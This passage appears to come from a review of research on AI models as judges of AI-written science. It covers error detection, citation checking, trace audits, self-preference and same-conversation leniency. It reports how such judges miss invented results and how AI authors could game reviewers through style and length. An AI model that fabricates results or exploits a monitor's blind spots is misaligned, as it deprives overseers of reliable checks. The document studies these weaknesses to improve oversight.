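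Text-only judges did well on numerical errors because the text contained everything needed to find them. Running code still helped in astrophysics, where Claude Opus 4.7 found 79.1% of numerical errors by reading and 91.1% when it could run Python inside Claude Code. Its detection of mathematical errors rose from 55.0% to 71.4%. In machine learning, running code didn't significantly change detection of either type, probably because those papers had less to check with code. They had a median of five displayed equations, compared with twelve in astrophysics.

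Citation errors were much harder to find in astrophysics. Skepthical found 46.7% of them, and no other system found more than 26.7%. Claude Code could have downloaded the cited papers too, but its logs show that it never did.

Skepthical's advantage on citations disappeared in machine learning, where three systems that didn't look up sources scored slightly higher. Zubeldia and colleagues offer two reasons. More of the machine-learning errors (14 of 45, against 4 of 45 in astrophysics) could be caught with general knowledge of the field, such as a famous method credited to the wrong paper. The models also caught more of the errors that should have required checking the source, apparently because they recall the machine-learning literature better. They can't recall papers published after their training, though, and new research often cites recent work.

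Skepthical missed about half of the citation errors even though it was required to retrieve sources. One likely reason is that it checks at most 13 statements per paper, so it may never have looked up some of the altered ones.

The choice of model mattered more than the tools. Given the one-sentence request, GPT-5.5 found 60.5% of the astrophysics errors, Claude Opus 4.7 found 36.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 11.9%. The gap was just as wide in machine learning, from 63.9% to 11.1%. The long instructions narrowed the gap in both fields. With those instructions, GPT-5.5 found as many astrophysics errors by reading alone as Claude Code did with its tools. Two small open models trained for reviewing found less than 3% of the errors in either field.

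Skepthical's overall lead in astrophysics does not isolate the effect of tools, because Skepthical also combines models from three companies and makes many more model calls than a single reviewer. None of the twelve systems received the experiments' code or logs, so the test does not show whether a judge with those records would catch an invented result.

### False alarms on clean copies

The false-positive rate in this test is the share of a reviewer's flags on the clean copies that the adjudicators judged clearly wrong. Skepthical's rate was 2.8% in astrophysics and 4.0% in machine learning. Most other systems stayed below 10%, but the three text-only models with long instructions ranged from 11.5% to 22.7% in machine learning.

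Despite these low rates, the reviewers still flagged clean papers. Skepthical raised 106 flags on the 15 clean astrophysics papers, about seven per paper. Only three of the flags counted as clearly wrong, and the rest were real issues or unclear cases. An editor who rejected every flagged paper would accept almost none, so someone still has to decide which flags are serious.

Mathematics flags were the least trustworthy. Among the stronger systems, 30% of mathematics flags were wrong in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning, compared with 3% of flags about general issues. A judge can in principle check a derivation from the text, but these judges often reported mathematical errors that weren't there. Zubeldia and colleagues used Skepthical's own mathematics module to decide which mathematics flags were false, so if the module makes a mistake, Skepthical is likely to make the same one and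 not be penalized for it.

The other false-positive figures are also less reliable than the detection figures. When the adjudicating models judged whether a general criticism was fair, their votes correlated at only 0.32 to 0.58, compared with at least 0.90 when they looked for a known error.

### Flawed methods and missing information

Hamroun tested models on errors closer to what a scientific reviewer worries about, rather than small, local ones such as a wrong number or a reversed citation. He took 200 articles published in 2026 by 20 journals, including *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell*, and planted one field-specific methodological or statistical flaw in each. Two proprietary and two open models reviewed the articles. The best model found 60.5% of the flaws and the worst found 17.0%.

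The models reviewed harshly but still missed many flaws. They recommended major revision or rejection in 75.6% of their reviews of the unaltered articles, yet even the best model missed about 40% of the flaws. One model gave that recommendation for all 200 articles, so its recommendation carried no information about any particular article.

Missing information is even harder to detect. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. His first set was too easy, so he began deleting text as well as altering it. In one paper, he removed the sentence explaining how the main outcome was calculated. The best system, GPT-5.5, found 71 of the final 100 errors, and Reviewer3, a commercial tool, found 30.

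Every system missed the same seven errors, all of which were deletions. One deletion removed the paper's statements about pre-registration (a public plan filed before the study) and about having reported every measure and exclusion. Without those statements, a reader can't rule out that the researchers tried many analyses and kept the one that worked. A careful reviewer would ask whether they had. Similarly, the write-ups in Epoch AI's test included little or nothing about the repeated training runs.

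Litvak did not measure false alarms, and the systems that caught more errors also tended to make more comments. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on the ten papers and Reviewer3 made 125, so some of GPT-5.5's lead may come from commenting more.

How a system reads a paper and what material it is given both affect which errors it catches. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026), a reviewer that keeps a running summary as it reads found 10 to 18 percentage points more of the faulty claims, reasoning and experiments than a single prompt did. For altered mathematical symbols, detection rose only from 45.8% to 47.3%. A summary helps a model connect distant passages, but it doesn't help the model check algebra. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) found that models given a manuscript's figures along with its text scored it slightly higher and caught fewer errors than models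 given the text alone.

Human reviewers also did poorly on this kind of test. *Variability among large language models in assessing CONSORT compliance* describes an experiment in which researchers put nine significant errors into reports of clinical trials. The peer reviewers found three on average, and nearly a quarter found one or none. According to Dudík, only one of 79 human reviews at a machine-learning conference identified an inserted flaw. The papers and errors differ too much to compare these results directly with those of the models.

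### Checking a claim against its source

Skepthical had to choose which citations to check, find the papers and then compare them with the claims. Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested only the last step in *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* They built a report on 25 general topics, from calculus to beekeeping, with many deliberately false or badly sourced claims. For each of 624 pairs of a claim and a cited web page, eight models judged whether the page was relevant and whether it supported the claim.

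One claim described a Taylor series as a finite sum and cited a page from a calculus textbook. The page covers Taylor series but defines them as infinite sums, so it is relevant but does not support the claim.

Six models voted on each of the 1,248 decisions to set the correct answers. A person then reviewed the votes and settled the 378 cases where the models disagreed. Because the person saw the models' votes, the answers may be biased towards them.

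The judges' chance-corrected agreement with these answers (kappa) ranged from 0.58 to 0.70 on factual support and from 0.32 to 0.64 on relevance. Leung and colleagues mainly report F1, which makes relevance look like the easier task because 79.3% of the pages were relevant. A judge that passed every page would score 0.88 on relevance, higher than six of the eight judges, and the best judge scored 0.908. Only 18.4% of the claims had support, so passing every claim would score just 0.31, while the judges scored between 0.65 and 0.75.

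The judges' F1 scores on factual support are too close to rank the models. They also don't show whether a judge more often accepts unsupported claims or rejects supported ones, which matters for verification. The published figures are enough to calculate the number of each kind of mistake for two of the judges.

| Judge | F1 | Unsupported claims accepted (of 509) | Supported claims rejected (of 115) |
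|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.750 | 15 (3%) | 37 (32%) |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.671 | 71 (14%) | 21 (18%) |

Claude Opus 4.6 is better for keeping out false citations, while GPT-5.4-mini would waste less of an author's time on citations that are fine.

The 3% acceptance rate for unsupported claims is far better than any result in the astrophysics test, probably partly because these judges were given the right source for every claim. The claims were also simpler than most scientific ones, and a web page on beekeeping is easier to check than a paper on dark matter. On the pairs that split the six voting models, none of them matched the person's final answer on factual support more than 67% of the time.

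### Reading the record of the work

Logs and code can reveal faults that aren't visible in the text, but a judge still has to notice them. *Time to REFLECT* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested this with research agents that answer questions by searching for evidence and writing a report. The researchers took the agents' step-by-step records and final reports and planted a single failure in each. Two people confirmed that the failure was present in the altered version and absent from the original, which produced 472 pairs of original and altered versions.

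Fourteen models acted as judges, scoring the original and the damaged version separately, and a judge succeeded if it gave the original a strictly higher score. The best success rates were 45.7% for failures in reasoning, 54.5% for those in tool use and 47.5% for those in the final report. Claude Opus 4.7, a strong general model, succeeded on only 19.3% of the reasoning failures.

A tie counts as a failure here, so a success rate below 50% does not mean that a judge did worse than a coin toss. A judge fails if it gives both versions 7 out of 10, for example, and ties are more likely when a long record has only one bad step. When the judges scored individual steps instead of the whole record, GPT-5.4's success rate on reasoning failures rose from 37.1% to 55.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 24.1% to 55.4%. So part of the problem is that one bad step hardly affects an overall score.

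A judge can also notice an error and still give the paper nearly the same score. In *PaperAnchor* (2026), three Claude models reviewed 60 recent papers before and after an edit that made some of the numbers wrong. The reviews often quoted the wrong numbers, but the scores barely moved. For Haiku and Sonnet, the two smaller models, the average drop was smaller than the difference between two reviews of the same unchanged paper, which was 3.8 to 4.8 points out of 100. Removing all the experiments and tables lowered the score by about 6 points with Opus, about 2.5 with Sonnet and not at all with Haiku. A developer who accepts papers based on the score alone could therefore let through one with no evidence in it.

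The agents that Wang and colleagues studied search for information and do not run experiments. An audit by Luo and colleagues, summarised in *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026), is closer to the question of AI-generated research. It covered hidden methodological failures, some naturally occurring and others induced, in the work of two AI-scientist systems. Audits that used only the manuscript were right 53.7% of the time on a balanced set, where guessing would be right about half the time. Accuracy rose to 81.5% with files from the research process. This is the closest result here to a direct test of the claim that a paper's text cannot show whether the research is sound, and it strongly supports that claim for failures of this kind.

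### What a pass means

An editor usually wants to know how likely a paper is to be flawed once a judge has passed it. We can illustrate this with the earlier hypothetical judge, which flags 60% of seriously flawed papers and 10% of sound ones.

Suppose 200 of 1,000 papers are flawed. The judge flags 120 of those and passes 80. Of the 800 sound papers, it flags 80 and passes 720. In total it passes 800 papers, of which 80 (10%) are flawed.

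At the failure rate in *Into the Unknown*, about 84%, the share rises to the 71% given earlier.

In general, with detection rate d and false-positive rate f,

odds of a flaw after a pass = odds before × (1 − d) / (1 − f)

For this judge the multiplier is 0.4/0.9, or about 0.44, so a pass cuts the odds that a paper is flawed by a little more than half, whatever they were before. Lowering the false-positive rate would hardly change the multiplier, because 1 − f is already close to 1. Raising the detection rate would help a lot, but the judge would have to catch about 98% of flawed papers to bring the 71% down to 10%.

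The same formula shows how much the records help. The second and third rows below use the accuracy figures from Luo and colleagues' audit, on the assumption that accuracy was the same for flawed and sound papers.

| Judge (illustration) | Flawed share of passed papers, if 20% are flawed at the start | If 84% are flawed at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Catches 60%, wrongly flags 10% | 10% | 71% |
| Manuscript only, 53.7% accurate | 18% | 82% |
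| With research files, 81.5% accurate | 5% | 55% |

A pass from the manuscript-only audit barely changes the probability that a paper is flawed. The share of papers that are flawed before any check is uncertain and depends on the agents and the task. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* also cites Beel and colleagues, who found wrong or invented numbers in four of seven AI-written manuscripts. In a batch with that share of flawed papers, 37% of the papers that the judge in the first row passed would be flawed.

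The calculation requires rates per paper, which most of the studies don't report. Zubeldia and colleagues' false-positive rate is a share of flags, not papers, so it can't replace the 10%. Their detection rate is per error, and a paper with several errors gives a judge several chances to catch one. A judge that independently catches each error 60% of the time will catch at least one of three errors 94% of the time. AI-written papers often have more than one fault, which would help the judge if the faults were visible in the text.

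### How planted errors differ from the errors agents make

Visible faults are probably overrepresented in these tests. Someone who plants an error usually changes only one passage, so it conflicts with something else in the paper. All the numerical errors in Zubeldia and colleagues' test work this way, so a detection rate of 80% or 90% measures how well a judge spots inconsistencies. An agent that invents a result will normally report the same figure throughout the paper, which leaves no such inconsistency to spot.

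A bug in the code also produces wrong values that agree across every table and figure. None of the planted-error tests on papers included a mismatch between paper and code, which was the most common integrity failure in Lee and colleagues' benchmark.

Another problem is that Litvak spread his errors evenly over the categories in his list, but nobody knows how often each kind occurs in real papers. He points out that the kinds models miss could be the most common or the most important. Journals and authors have also had a chance to remove the easy errors from published papers, and some agents now proofread their own drafts, so the errors that remain are ones that an earlier check missed.

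Tests with natural errors are rare because someone has to find the errors first. Alexis Akira Toda tested Gemini, Claude, ChatGPT and the review tool Refine on four published papers in economic theory, each with an error he had helped identify or correct. No model located a true error without substantial human guidance, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *How well does current AI find errors in economics papers?* (2026). ChatGPT Pro sometimes built a counterexample or a corrected proof once he had pointed it in the right direction. Four papers is a tiny sample, and models have become much better at mathematics since he published the results in June 2026. But the errors were in proofs, which a judge can check from the text alone, and the models did far worse than the detection rates for planted mathematical errors would suggest.

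## Whether judges favour their own model's work and its style

A judge may also overlook an error because its own model produced the work. Developers often build an AI researcher and its reviewer from the same model, or from two models by the same company, so favouritism would weaken a check they depend on. But a judge that rates its own model's work highly isn't necessarily biased, because that work may be better.

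### Separating favouritism from quality

Suppose model A reviews two AI-written papers, one by itself and one by model B. It gives its own paper 7.5 out of 10 and B's paper 6.0. A neutral rater gives the same papers 7.0 and 6.2. A's self-preference is the gap between its two scores minus the neutral rater's gap:

(7.5 − 6.0) − (7.0 − 6.2) = 1.5 − 0.8 = 0.7

A's paper really was better, which explains 0.8 points of the gap. The other 0.7 points are self-preference.

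General leniency doesn't affect this measure. If A added a point to every paper's score, the result would still be 0.7. However, a judge that spreads its scores twice as widely as the neutral rater would turn a gap of 0.8 into 1.6 without favouring any model, so some researchers compare ranks instead. The measure also understates the bias if the neutral rater overrates A's paper too, perhaps because it favours the same style.

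This correction isn't possible for GPT-6-Astra's lead on integrity in Lee and colleagues' benchmark, because the pass rates all come from its own gradings.

### Recognition and predictability as explanations

Much of the research on this bias goes back to a 2024 paper, *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, in which Panickssery, Bowman and Feng had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarise news articles. Each model then chose between its own summary and one by another model or a person, without being told who had written which. The models tended to favour their own summaries. People also preferred GPT-4's summaries, but much less strongly than GPT-4 did, choosing them in 57% of comparisons with GPT-3.5's and 63% with Llama 2's.

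Panickssery and colleagues suspected that the models preferred their own summaries because they recognised them. Without fine-tuning (further training on a narrow task), GPT-4 picked out its own summary 73.5% of the time. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on 500 examples of this task raised their accuracy above 90%. The better a model recognised its own summaries, the more strongly it preferred them, and the relationship was roughly linear. Models fine-tuned on unrelated tasks, such as comparing lengths or counting vowels, followed the same relationship.

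The correlation suggests that models prefer their own summaries because they recognise them, but Panickssery and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't prove this. The fine-tuning also made the models more confident when choosing between two summaries, which could strengthen the measures of both recognition and preference.

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri offered a rival account the same year. According to Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, they found that judges rate text more highly than people do when the text has low perplexity. Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a model:

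perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ)

Here N is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to token i, given the tokens before it. If every token had a probability of 1/10, the perplexity would be 10. A model generates text by picking tokens to which it gives a high probability, so its own text usually has low perplexity for it. On this account, the judge would favour any text with low perplexity for it, whoever wrote it.

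The two accounts make different predictions about what happens when someone rewords a text or changes its label.

| Change | If recognition causes the preference | If predictability causes it |
|---|---|---|
| The judge no longer recognises its own text, but finds it equally predictable | The preference disappears | The preference stays |
| Another model's text becomes more predictable, but the judge doesn't take it for its own | No change | The judge rates it higher |
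| The text stays the same, but a label names the judge as its author | The judge may rate it higher | No change |

Ordinary paraphrasing usually makes a model's text both harder for that model to recognise and less predictable to it. If the model's preference for the text weakens after paraphrasing, either change could be the reason.

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) avoided the problem by removing the models' writing. Ten models each picked 20 items from a pool of 200 ready-made story ingredients, such as characters and events, and repeated this 30 times. Their selections differed enough that a simple classifier could identify the model behind a selection 50.7% of the time, against 10% by chance.

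The same ten models then scored the selections from 1 to 7, with the source of each one hidden. Kimi K2.6 scored its own selections 1.09 points higher than the others, but most of the other judges also rated Kimi's selections highly. Chae and colleagues adjusted for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges, and left out two judges that gave nearly everything the same score. The remaining self-preference was 0.003 points.

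The judges scored a selection 0.43 points higher when the prompt labelled it "your own selection" than when the prompt attributed it to "another language model", regardless of its actual source. Six of the ten judges both raised their scores under the first label and lowered them under the second.

Chae and colleagues take this as evidence against the predictability account, since a model's own choices should be the most familiar to it. The blind result is only weak evidence against that account, because perplexity concerns wording and all the wording came from the same pool. The label result is harder to explain by predictability. But the judge was told that the work was its own, so this result doesn't show that a judge can recognise its own work unaided.

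### Mistakes that judges also make for other authors

Both accounts assume that the preference exists. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, question how much of it is real. A model that can't answer a question will often also struggle to tell a good answer from a bad one, so it may choose its own wrong answer by mistake. Earlier studies would have counted that choice as self-preference.

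Their test compares the judge with itself:

1. Take a question on which the judge's own answer is worse than a reference model's answer, according to an answer key or a group of outside models.
2. Show the judge both answers and record the probability that it chooses its own.
3. Find other models whose answers to the same question are also worse than the reference answer.
4. Show the judge each of those answers beside the same reference answer, and record the average probability that it chooses the worse one.
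5. Subtract the second probability from the first, and average the difference over all such questions.
6. Test whether the average is significantly above zero.

If the judge is simply making mistakes, it should choose another model's bad answer as often as its own. A positive difference means that it favours its own bad answers. The table shows four of the results, and its third column is calculated from the other two.

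| Judge and task | Chose its own worse answer | Chose another model's worse answer | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, multiple-choice knowledge questions | 62.0% | 42.7% | +19.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, programming | 37.8% | 31.3% | +6.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, mathematics | 30.6% | 35.7% | −5.1 |
| GPT-4, news summaries | 47.2% | 70.0% | −22.8 |

Roytburg and colleagues reran four earlier studies with this baseline, and only 51% of the earlier examples stayed statistically significant. An example appears to mean one judge on one dataset rather than a single answer. The results of Panickssery and colleagues did not hold with this baseline. On the news summaries from that study, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 were less likely to choose their own weaker summaries than other models' weaker summaries.

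On average, the baseline accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference. That average understates the remaining bias for some judges, because remaining self-preference below zero counts as a reduction of more than 100%. Qwen2.5-72B kept almost a third of its original 62.0% self-preference on the knowledge questions. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the remaining self-preference on those questions rose steadily with model size, from 2.8 points for the smallest model tested to 19.3 for the largest. Asking judges to reason step by step before choosing did not reliably help.

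Mahbub and Feng tested whether synonyms and paraphrasing remove self-preference on reading-comprehension questions. When Roytburg and colleagues applied their baseline correction to that set-up, two of the three judges showed no self-preference even before the rewording.

The baseline ensures that both answers are worse than the reference, but one may still be much worse than the other. Roytburg and colleagues got similar results when they used only answers with the same mistake, or only models of similar ability. For open-ended tasks such as summaries, they used other models to determine which answer was worse, so any preferences those models share could distort the result.

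A judge may let bad research through because it favours its own model's work or because it doesn't understand the problem. Using another company's model as the judge should remove the favouritism, but it helps with the lack of understanding only if the new judge understands the problem better.

### Newer models give mixed results

Ansari and colleagues found the clearest evidence of self-preference in current models. Eight models answered 620 questions from practising US physicians. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question, without seeing which model had written each one. The researchers compared each model's ranking of its own answer with the other seven models' rankings of the same answer, so that ranking a good answer highly would not count as self-preference.

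The table gives average places, where 1 is best. The second and third columns follow from the published win rates and differences.

| Judge | Place it gave its own answers | Place other judges gave them | Places closer to first |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.7 | 4.7 | 2.94 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.4 | 3.7 | 2.22 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 2.8 | 4.1 | 1.24 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.97 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 5.9 | 6.6 | 0.73 |
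| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.0 | 4.7 | 0.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.8 | 4.5 | 0.65 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 6.7 | 7.0 | 0.32 |

All eight judges ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did, by 1.22 places on average. This was true even of the two Qwen models, which ranked their own answers near the bottom. Claude Opus 5's bias looks moderate, but the other judges placed its answers second on average, so it could hardly have ranked them more than one place higher.

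Scores alone would have hidden some of the judges' preference for their own answers. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower (out of 5) than the other judges did, but ranked them more than two places higher. It probably scored every answer strictly.

The weak point of this study is that it uses the other models as the neutral rater. Physicians had not finished their review when Ansari and colleagues published. GPT-5.6 Sol may detect a strength in its own answers that the other models miss, but it is unlikely that all eight judges would do so with their own work.

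Using a different model from the same company as the judge may not prevent favouritism. Judges ranked answers from their own company's two models 1.27 places higher than judges from other companies did. That figure includes judges' rankings of their own answers, so it doesn't show how much a judge favours the other model from its company.

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, found that eight of 20 judges favoured their own answers, nine disfavoured them and three were close to neutral. They used pairs of answers that two outside models had scored within 0.25 points of each other on a 10-point scale. They measured how often each judge chose its own answer in both presentation orders, then subtracted a baseline, which was how often it chose a given answer in both orders when neither answer was its own. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose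 its own answer in 74.1% of pairs against a baseline of 43.4%, a bias of +0.307. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own in 19.3% against a baseline of 42.2%, a bias of −0.229.

Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, found no self-preference in the one model they tested for it. When GPT-OSS-120b rated its own summaries, their win rate was within 1.5 points of the rate from three other judges. Ordinary disagreements between judges about a model's win rate reached 15.5 points, so a small bias could have gone unnoticed.

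Style bias could explain much of this variation, since a judge may favour the style it writes in. Yang and colleagues' baseline doesn't remove this effect, because it counts every pair of other models' answers in both directions, so a preference for one style cancels out there but not in pairs that include the judge's own answer. Style bias would also fit Chae and colleagues' finding of no blind self-preference once they had removed the models' writing. When a model checks research, hiding the author's name doesn't remove a preference for the author's style.

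### AI-assisted reviews of AI-assisted papers

*Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* is the largest study of favouritism in real peer review, covering more than 125,000 paper-review pairs from ICLR, NeurIPS and ICML. It counts a paper or review as AI-assisted if a word-frequency method estimates that a language model produced more than 15% of the text.

In the ICLR data, AI-assisted reviews scored papers higher than other reviews did, by 0.63 points on a 10-point scale for AI-assisted papers and by 0.25 points for other papers. The 0.38-point difference initially looked like favouritism towards AI-assisted papers.

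But the two groups of papers were not equally good. The researchers set aside one human review per paper as a rough measure of quality. AI-assisted reviews were 0.4 to 0.5 points more lenient on weak papers, those this human review had scored 3 or lower, and no more lenient on strong papers. AI-assisted papers made up 6.2% of the weak papers and 2.2% of the strong ones.

An invented example shows how this can be mistaken for favouritism. Suppose AI-assisted reviewers add 0.5 points to every weak paper, whether or not it is AI-assisted, and nothing to stronger papers. If 60% of AI-assisted papers are weak, the average AI-assisted paper gains 0.3 points. If 30% of unassisted papers are weak, the average unassisted paper gains 0.15. The reviewers appear to favour AI-assisted papers by 0.15 points, although they treat equally weak papers alike.

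Comparing reviews of the same paper avoids most of this problem. On papers with both kinds of review, the difference shrank from 0.38 to 0.10 points and was no longer clearly distinguishable from chance (p = 0.058). It was not significant at any level of quality. One analysis still found a difference of about 0.5 points for middling papers, but it compared reviews of different papers, so it is still subject to this problem.

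The researchers also had GPT-4o write complete reviews of ICLR 2025 papers. It scored AI-assisted papers 2.25 points higher than human reviewers did, and other papers 1.62 points higher. The larger margin for AI-assisted papers could reflect lower human scores rather than favouritism, because GPT-4o gave almost every paper a 6 or a 7. A score of 6.5 is 3.5 points above a human score of 3, but only half a point above a 6. The difference in margins disappeared among accepted papers, which are more alike in quality.

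None of this tests how a judge treats its own model's paper. The author and the reviewer may have used different models, and the detection method doesn't identify which models they used. In the real reviews, people chose the scores and may have used a model only to polish their wording. Most importantly, help with 15% of a paper's text is very different from an AI system doing the research. The study is good evidence that AI-assisted reviewers don't generally favour AI-assisted authors, but a reviewer built from the same model as an AI researcher could still be biased towards its work.

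### Length and appendices

Style bias can help a generator whichever model does the judging. Length is the easiest feature to measure. In Zarei and colleagues' study, the longer summary won 74% of the comparisons in which a judge chose a winner. When the models rewrote their summaries so that nearly all were within 10% of a set length, the longer summary's share fell to 57%. For the medical answers that Ansari and colleagues studied, doubling the length was associated with a rise of 1.31 places out of eight.

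Neither result measures style alone, because a longer text can contain more information. Cutting a summary removes facts along with words, and a longer medical answer may be more complete. Another experiment, which Ansari and colleagues cite, better separates style from content by pairing long answers with unrelated questions. Some judges still gave those answers high scores. Since the answers had no relevant content, the high scores must have come from their length or writing.

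*AI Reviews Are Biased Towards the Appendix* (Ghosh, Saim and Jiang, 2026) cites work in which authors could manipulate a model's review just by rewording or restyling their paper. An AI system could exploit this more easily than a human author because it can produce many polished versions of a paper with little effort.

To study where reviewers look for problems, Ghosh and colleagues had four recent OpenAI and Anthropic models review 800 papers from 2026 and 2027 conferences, then traced each criticism to a section of the paper. On ICLR 2027 papers, 62% of the models' criticisms involved the appendix, compared with 8.4% of human criticisms of ICLR papers from 2021 to 2024. For GPT-5, an older model, the share was less than 30%.

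The exact gap is uncertain because the human and AI reviews covered different papers from different years, and all the papers had long appendices. The share rose to 27.6% in human reviews for ICLR 2027, which appeared after the newest models came out. Ghosh and colleagues suspect that reviewers were using those models.

They call this a bias because the models treat supporting details as if they mattered as much as the main argument. But it isn't a style bias in the usual sense, because nobody changed the papers' wording or layout while keeping the substance the same, and a mistake in an appendix is a mistake of substance. Only 14% of the models' criticisms came from the appendix alone. Many came from comparing it with the main text, which is useful in a verifier. One, for example, was that the same term had different weights in an equation and in the appendix.

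A paper with a detailed appendix gives a judge more to criticise than one that leaves the details out, so a judge that counts criticisms could mark a paper down for disclosing more. Ghosh and colleagues did not examine scores or check whether the criticisms were right, so it's unknown how often this happens.

### Labels and AI-use statements

Experiments that change only the authorship label separate presentation from substance more cleanly. Chae and colleagues repeated their experiment with 90 AI-written research proposals after another model had rewritten them in a uniform style. Judges rated a proposal 0.20 points higher overall, out of 10, when the prompt labelled it as their own rather than another model's. They also rated it 0.24 points higher for novelty but 0.12 lower for feasibility. The proposal's actual author made no significant difference. That doesn't rule out self-preference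 when authors are hidden, because the researchers had paired proposals that had received similar blind scores.

When Ansari and colleagues revealed which model had written each medical answer, self-preference fell slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15 places. The labels were always accurate, but they gave product names, which a judge may not connect with itself. Names also carry reputations. In an earlier study that Chae and colleagues describe, three judges gave higher scores to blog posts labelled "Claude" and lower scores to those labelled "Gemini". Hiding names is still sensible, but the medical results suggest that it removes very little self-preference. A judge has an even clearer sign of authorship when it reviews work in the same conversation where it produced that work.

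Conferences now require authors to state how they used AI, and this statement is the most relevant label for AI-generated research. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* tested its effect by changing only that statement in 150 ICLR 2027 submissions. The table shows how much the average rating changed, on a scale from 0 to 10, compared with a statement that the authors had used no AI. The reviewers gave only a rating, except in the last column, where they wrote a review first.

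| Reviewer | AI helped with writing | AI agent ran the research, authors checked it | AI did everything | AI did everything, with a written review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | −0.01 | −0.11 | −2.42 | n/a |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +0.03 | −0.13 | −0.45 | −0.22 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | −0.05 | −0.19 | −0.37 | −0.27 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | +0.07 | −0.14 | −4.12 | −0.51 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −0.03 | −0.09 | −0.42 | −0.47 |
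| Gemini 4 Argon | −0.06 | −0.48 | −0.52 | −0.43 |

No reviewer significantly penalised help with writing or, where they rated it, help with code or research. Jev, Sonnet and Argon significantly penalised the AI agent, and all six reviewers penalised a paper that AI had supposedly produced alone. Flash took off more than four points when it gave only a rating, but about half a point when it wrote a review first.

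Even the small penalties could change decisions. The researchers simulated a conference that accepts the 27.4% of papers that one AI reviewer rates highest. When a single accepted paper disclosed that an AI agent had run the research, the three reviewers with a significant penalty rejected it 8 to 18 percentage points more often than they would on a repeat review without the disclosure.

The researchers call this a bias because the reviewers lowered the rating without checking any code or data. However, unlike a paper's style, an AI-use statement describes how the work was done, which can be relevant. Most of the AI-written papers in Lee and colleagues' benchmark failed an integrity check, which is a reason to trust such papers less. But the reviewer can't tell from the statement whether a particular paper is sound, and a penalty rewards authors who hide what their AI systems did. The researchers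 suggest that conferences collect the statement but consider not showing it to an AI reviewer. A conference could instead use it to decide which papers' code and logs to check.

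## Whether reviewing in the same conversation makes a judge lenient

An AI research agent often reviews its paper in the same conversation where it wrote the paper. Any effect of this is separate from a model's tendency to favour its own work, because the same model can also review the paper in a fresh session. If the two reviews differ systematically, the model can't be the cause.

### Why the conversation might matter

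Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, draws several possible explanations from earlier research:

- Anchoring: information that comes early in a conversation pulls later judgments towards it. An agent that has already argued for its choice of test data may start its review from that argument.
- Ownership: a model may correct an error in text that a user supplies, but leave the same error alone in its own reply.
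- Lost detail: a conversation that produces a document often exceeds 50,000 tokens, while the document itself typically has 5,000 or fewer. Models give less weight to the middle of a long input, and they perform worse as the input grows.

Pasting the paper into a user's message would stop presenting it as the model's own work, but the model would still see its earlier reasoning. A fresh session removes all of these possible causes of leniency at once, so if reviews improve, we can't tell which cause was responsible. It also removes information that a reviewer could use, such as the original request and the record of failed runs.

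### Errors in a model's own words

The ownership explanation has the most direct evidence. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025), Google's Gemma 3 12B chose between two latitudes for a city and then got a chance to reconsider, sometimes with advice that supposedly came from another model. Gemma changed its answer 13.1% of the time when it could see its first answer and 32.5% when it couldn't. When it saw its first answer and got no advice, it never changed it. The effect disappeared when the prompt attributed the visible answer to another model.

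However, the models gave opposing advice more weight than its stated accuracy justified. A model may therefore keep its work unchanged until someone criticises it, then revise it too readily. The questions were simple and factual, and the models are now old.

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, placed the same error either in a user's message or in the model's own reply, and measured how often the model still reached the right answer. The "self-correction blind spot" is the relative drop in accuracy:

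1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message)

The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models. This means roughly that, of every 100 errors the models corrected for a user, they left 65 uncorrected in their own replies. The 14 were seven Qwen models from Alibaba, four Llama models from Meta, DeepSeek-V3, Microsoft's phi-4 and Mistral Small. None used extended reasoning. The newest commercial model Tsui tested, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 from May 2025, had a smaller blind spot, about 41% on average.

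| Task for Claude Sonnet 4 | Right answer, error in user's message | Right answer, error in own reply | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions, such as 1 + 1 | 99.7% | 42.7% | 57.2% |
| School mathematics | 97.4% | 65.5% | 32.8% |
| Harder mathematics | 87.7% | 57.6% | 34.4% |

Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, had a small blind spot or none. When its own reply contained an error, Qwen3-14B reached the right answer 11.7% of the time with reasoning off and 84.3% with it on. The 64.5% figure therefore probably overstates the problem for current models, most of which reason.

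The test also differs from a review because Tsui let the models continue writing without asking them to check their replies, so a model could fail just by ending its reply. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%, and an explicit request for a review might help similarly.

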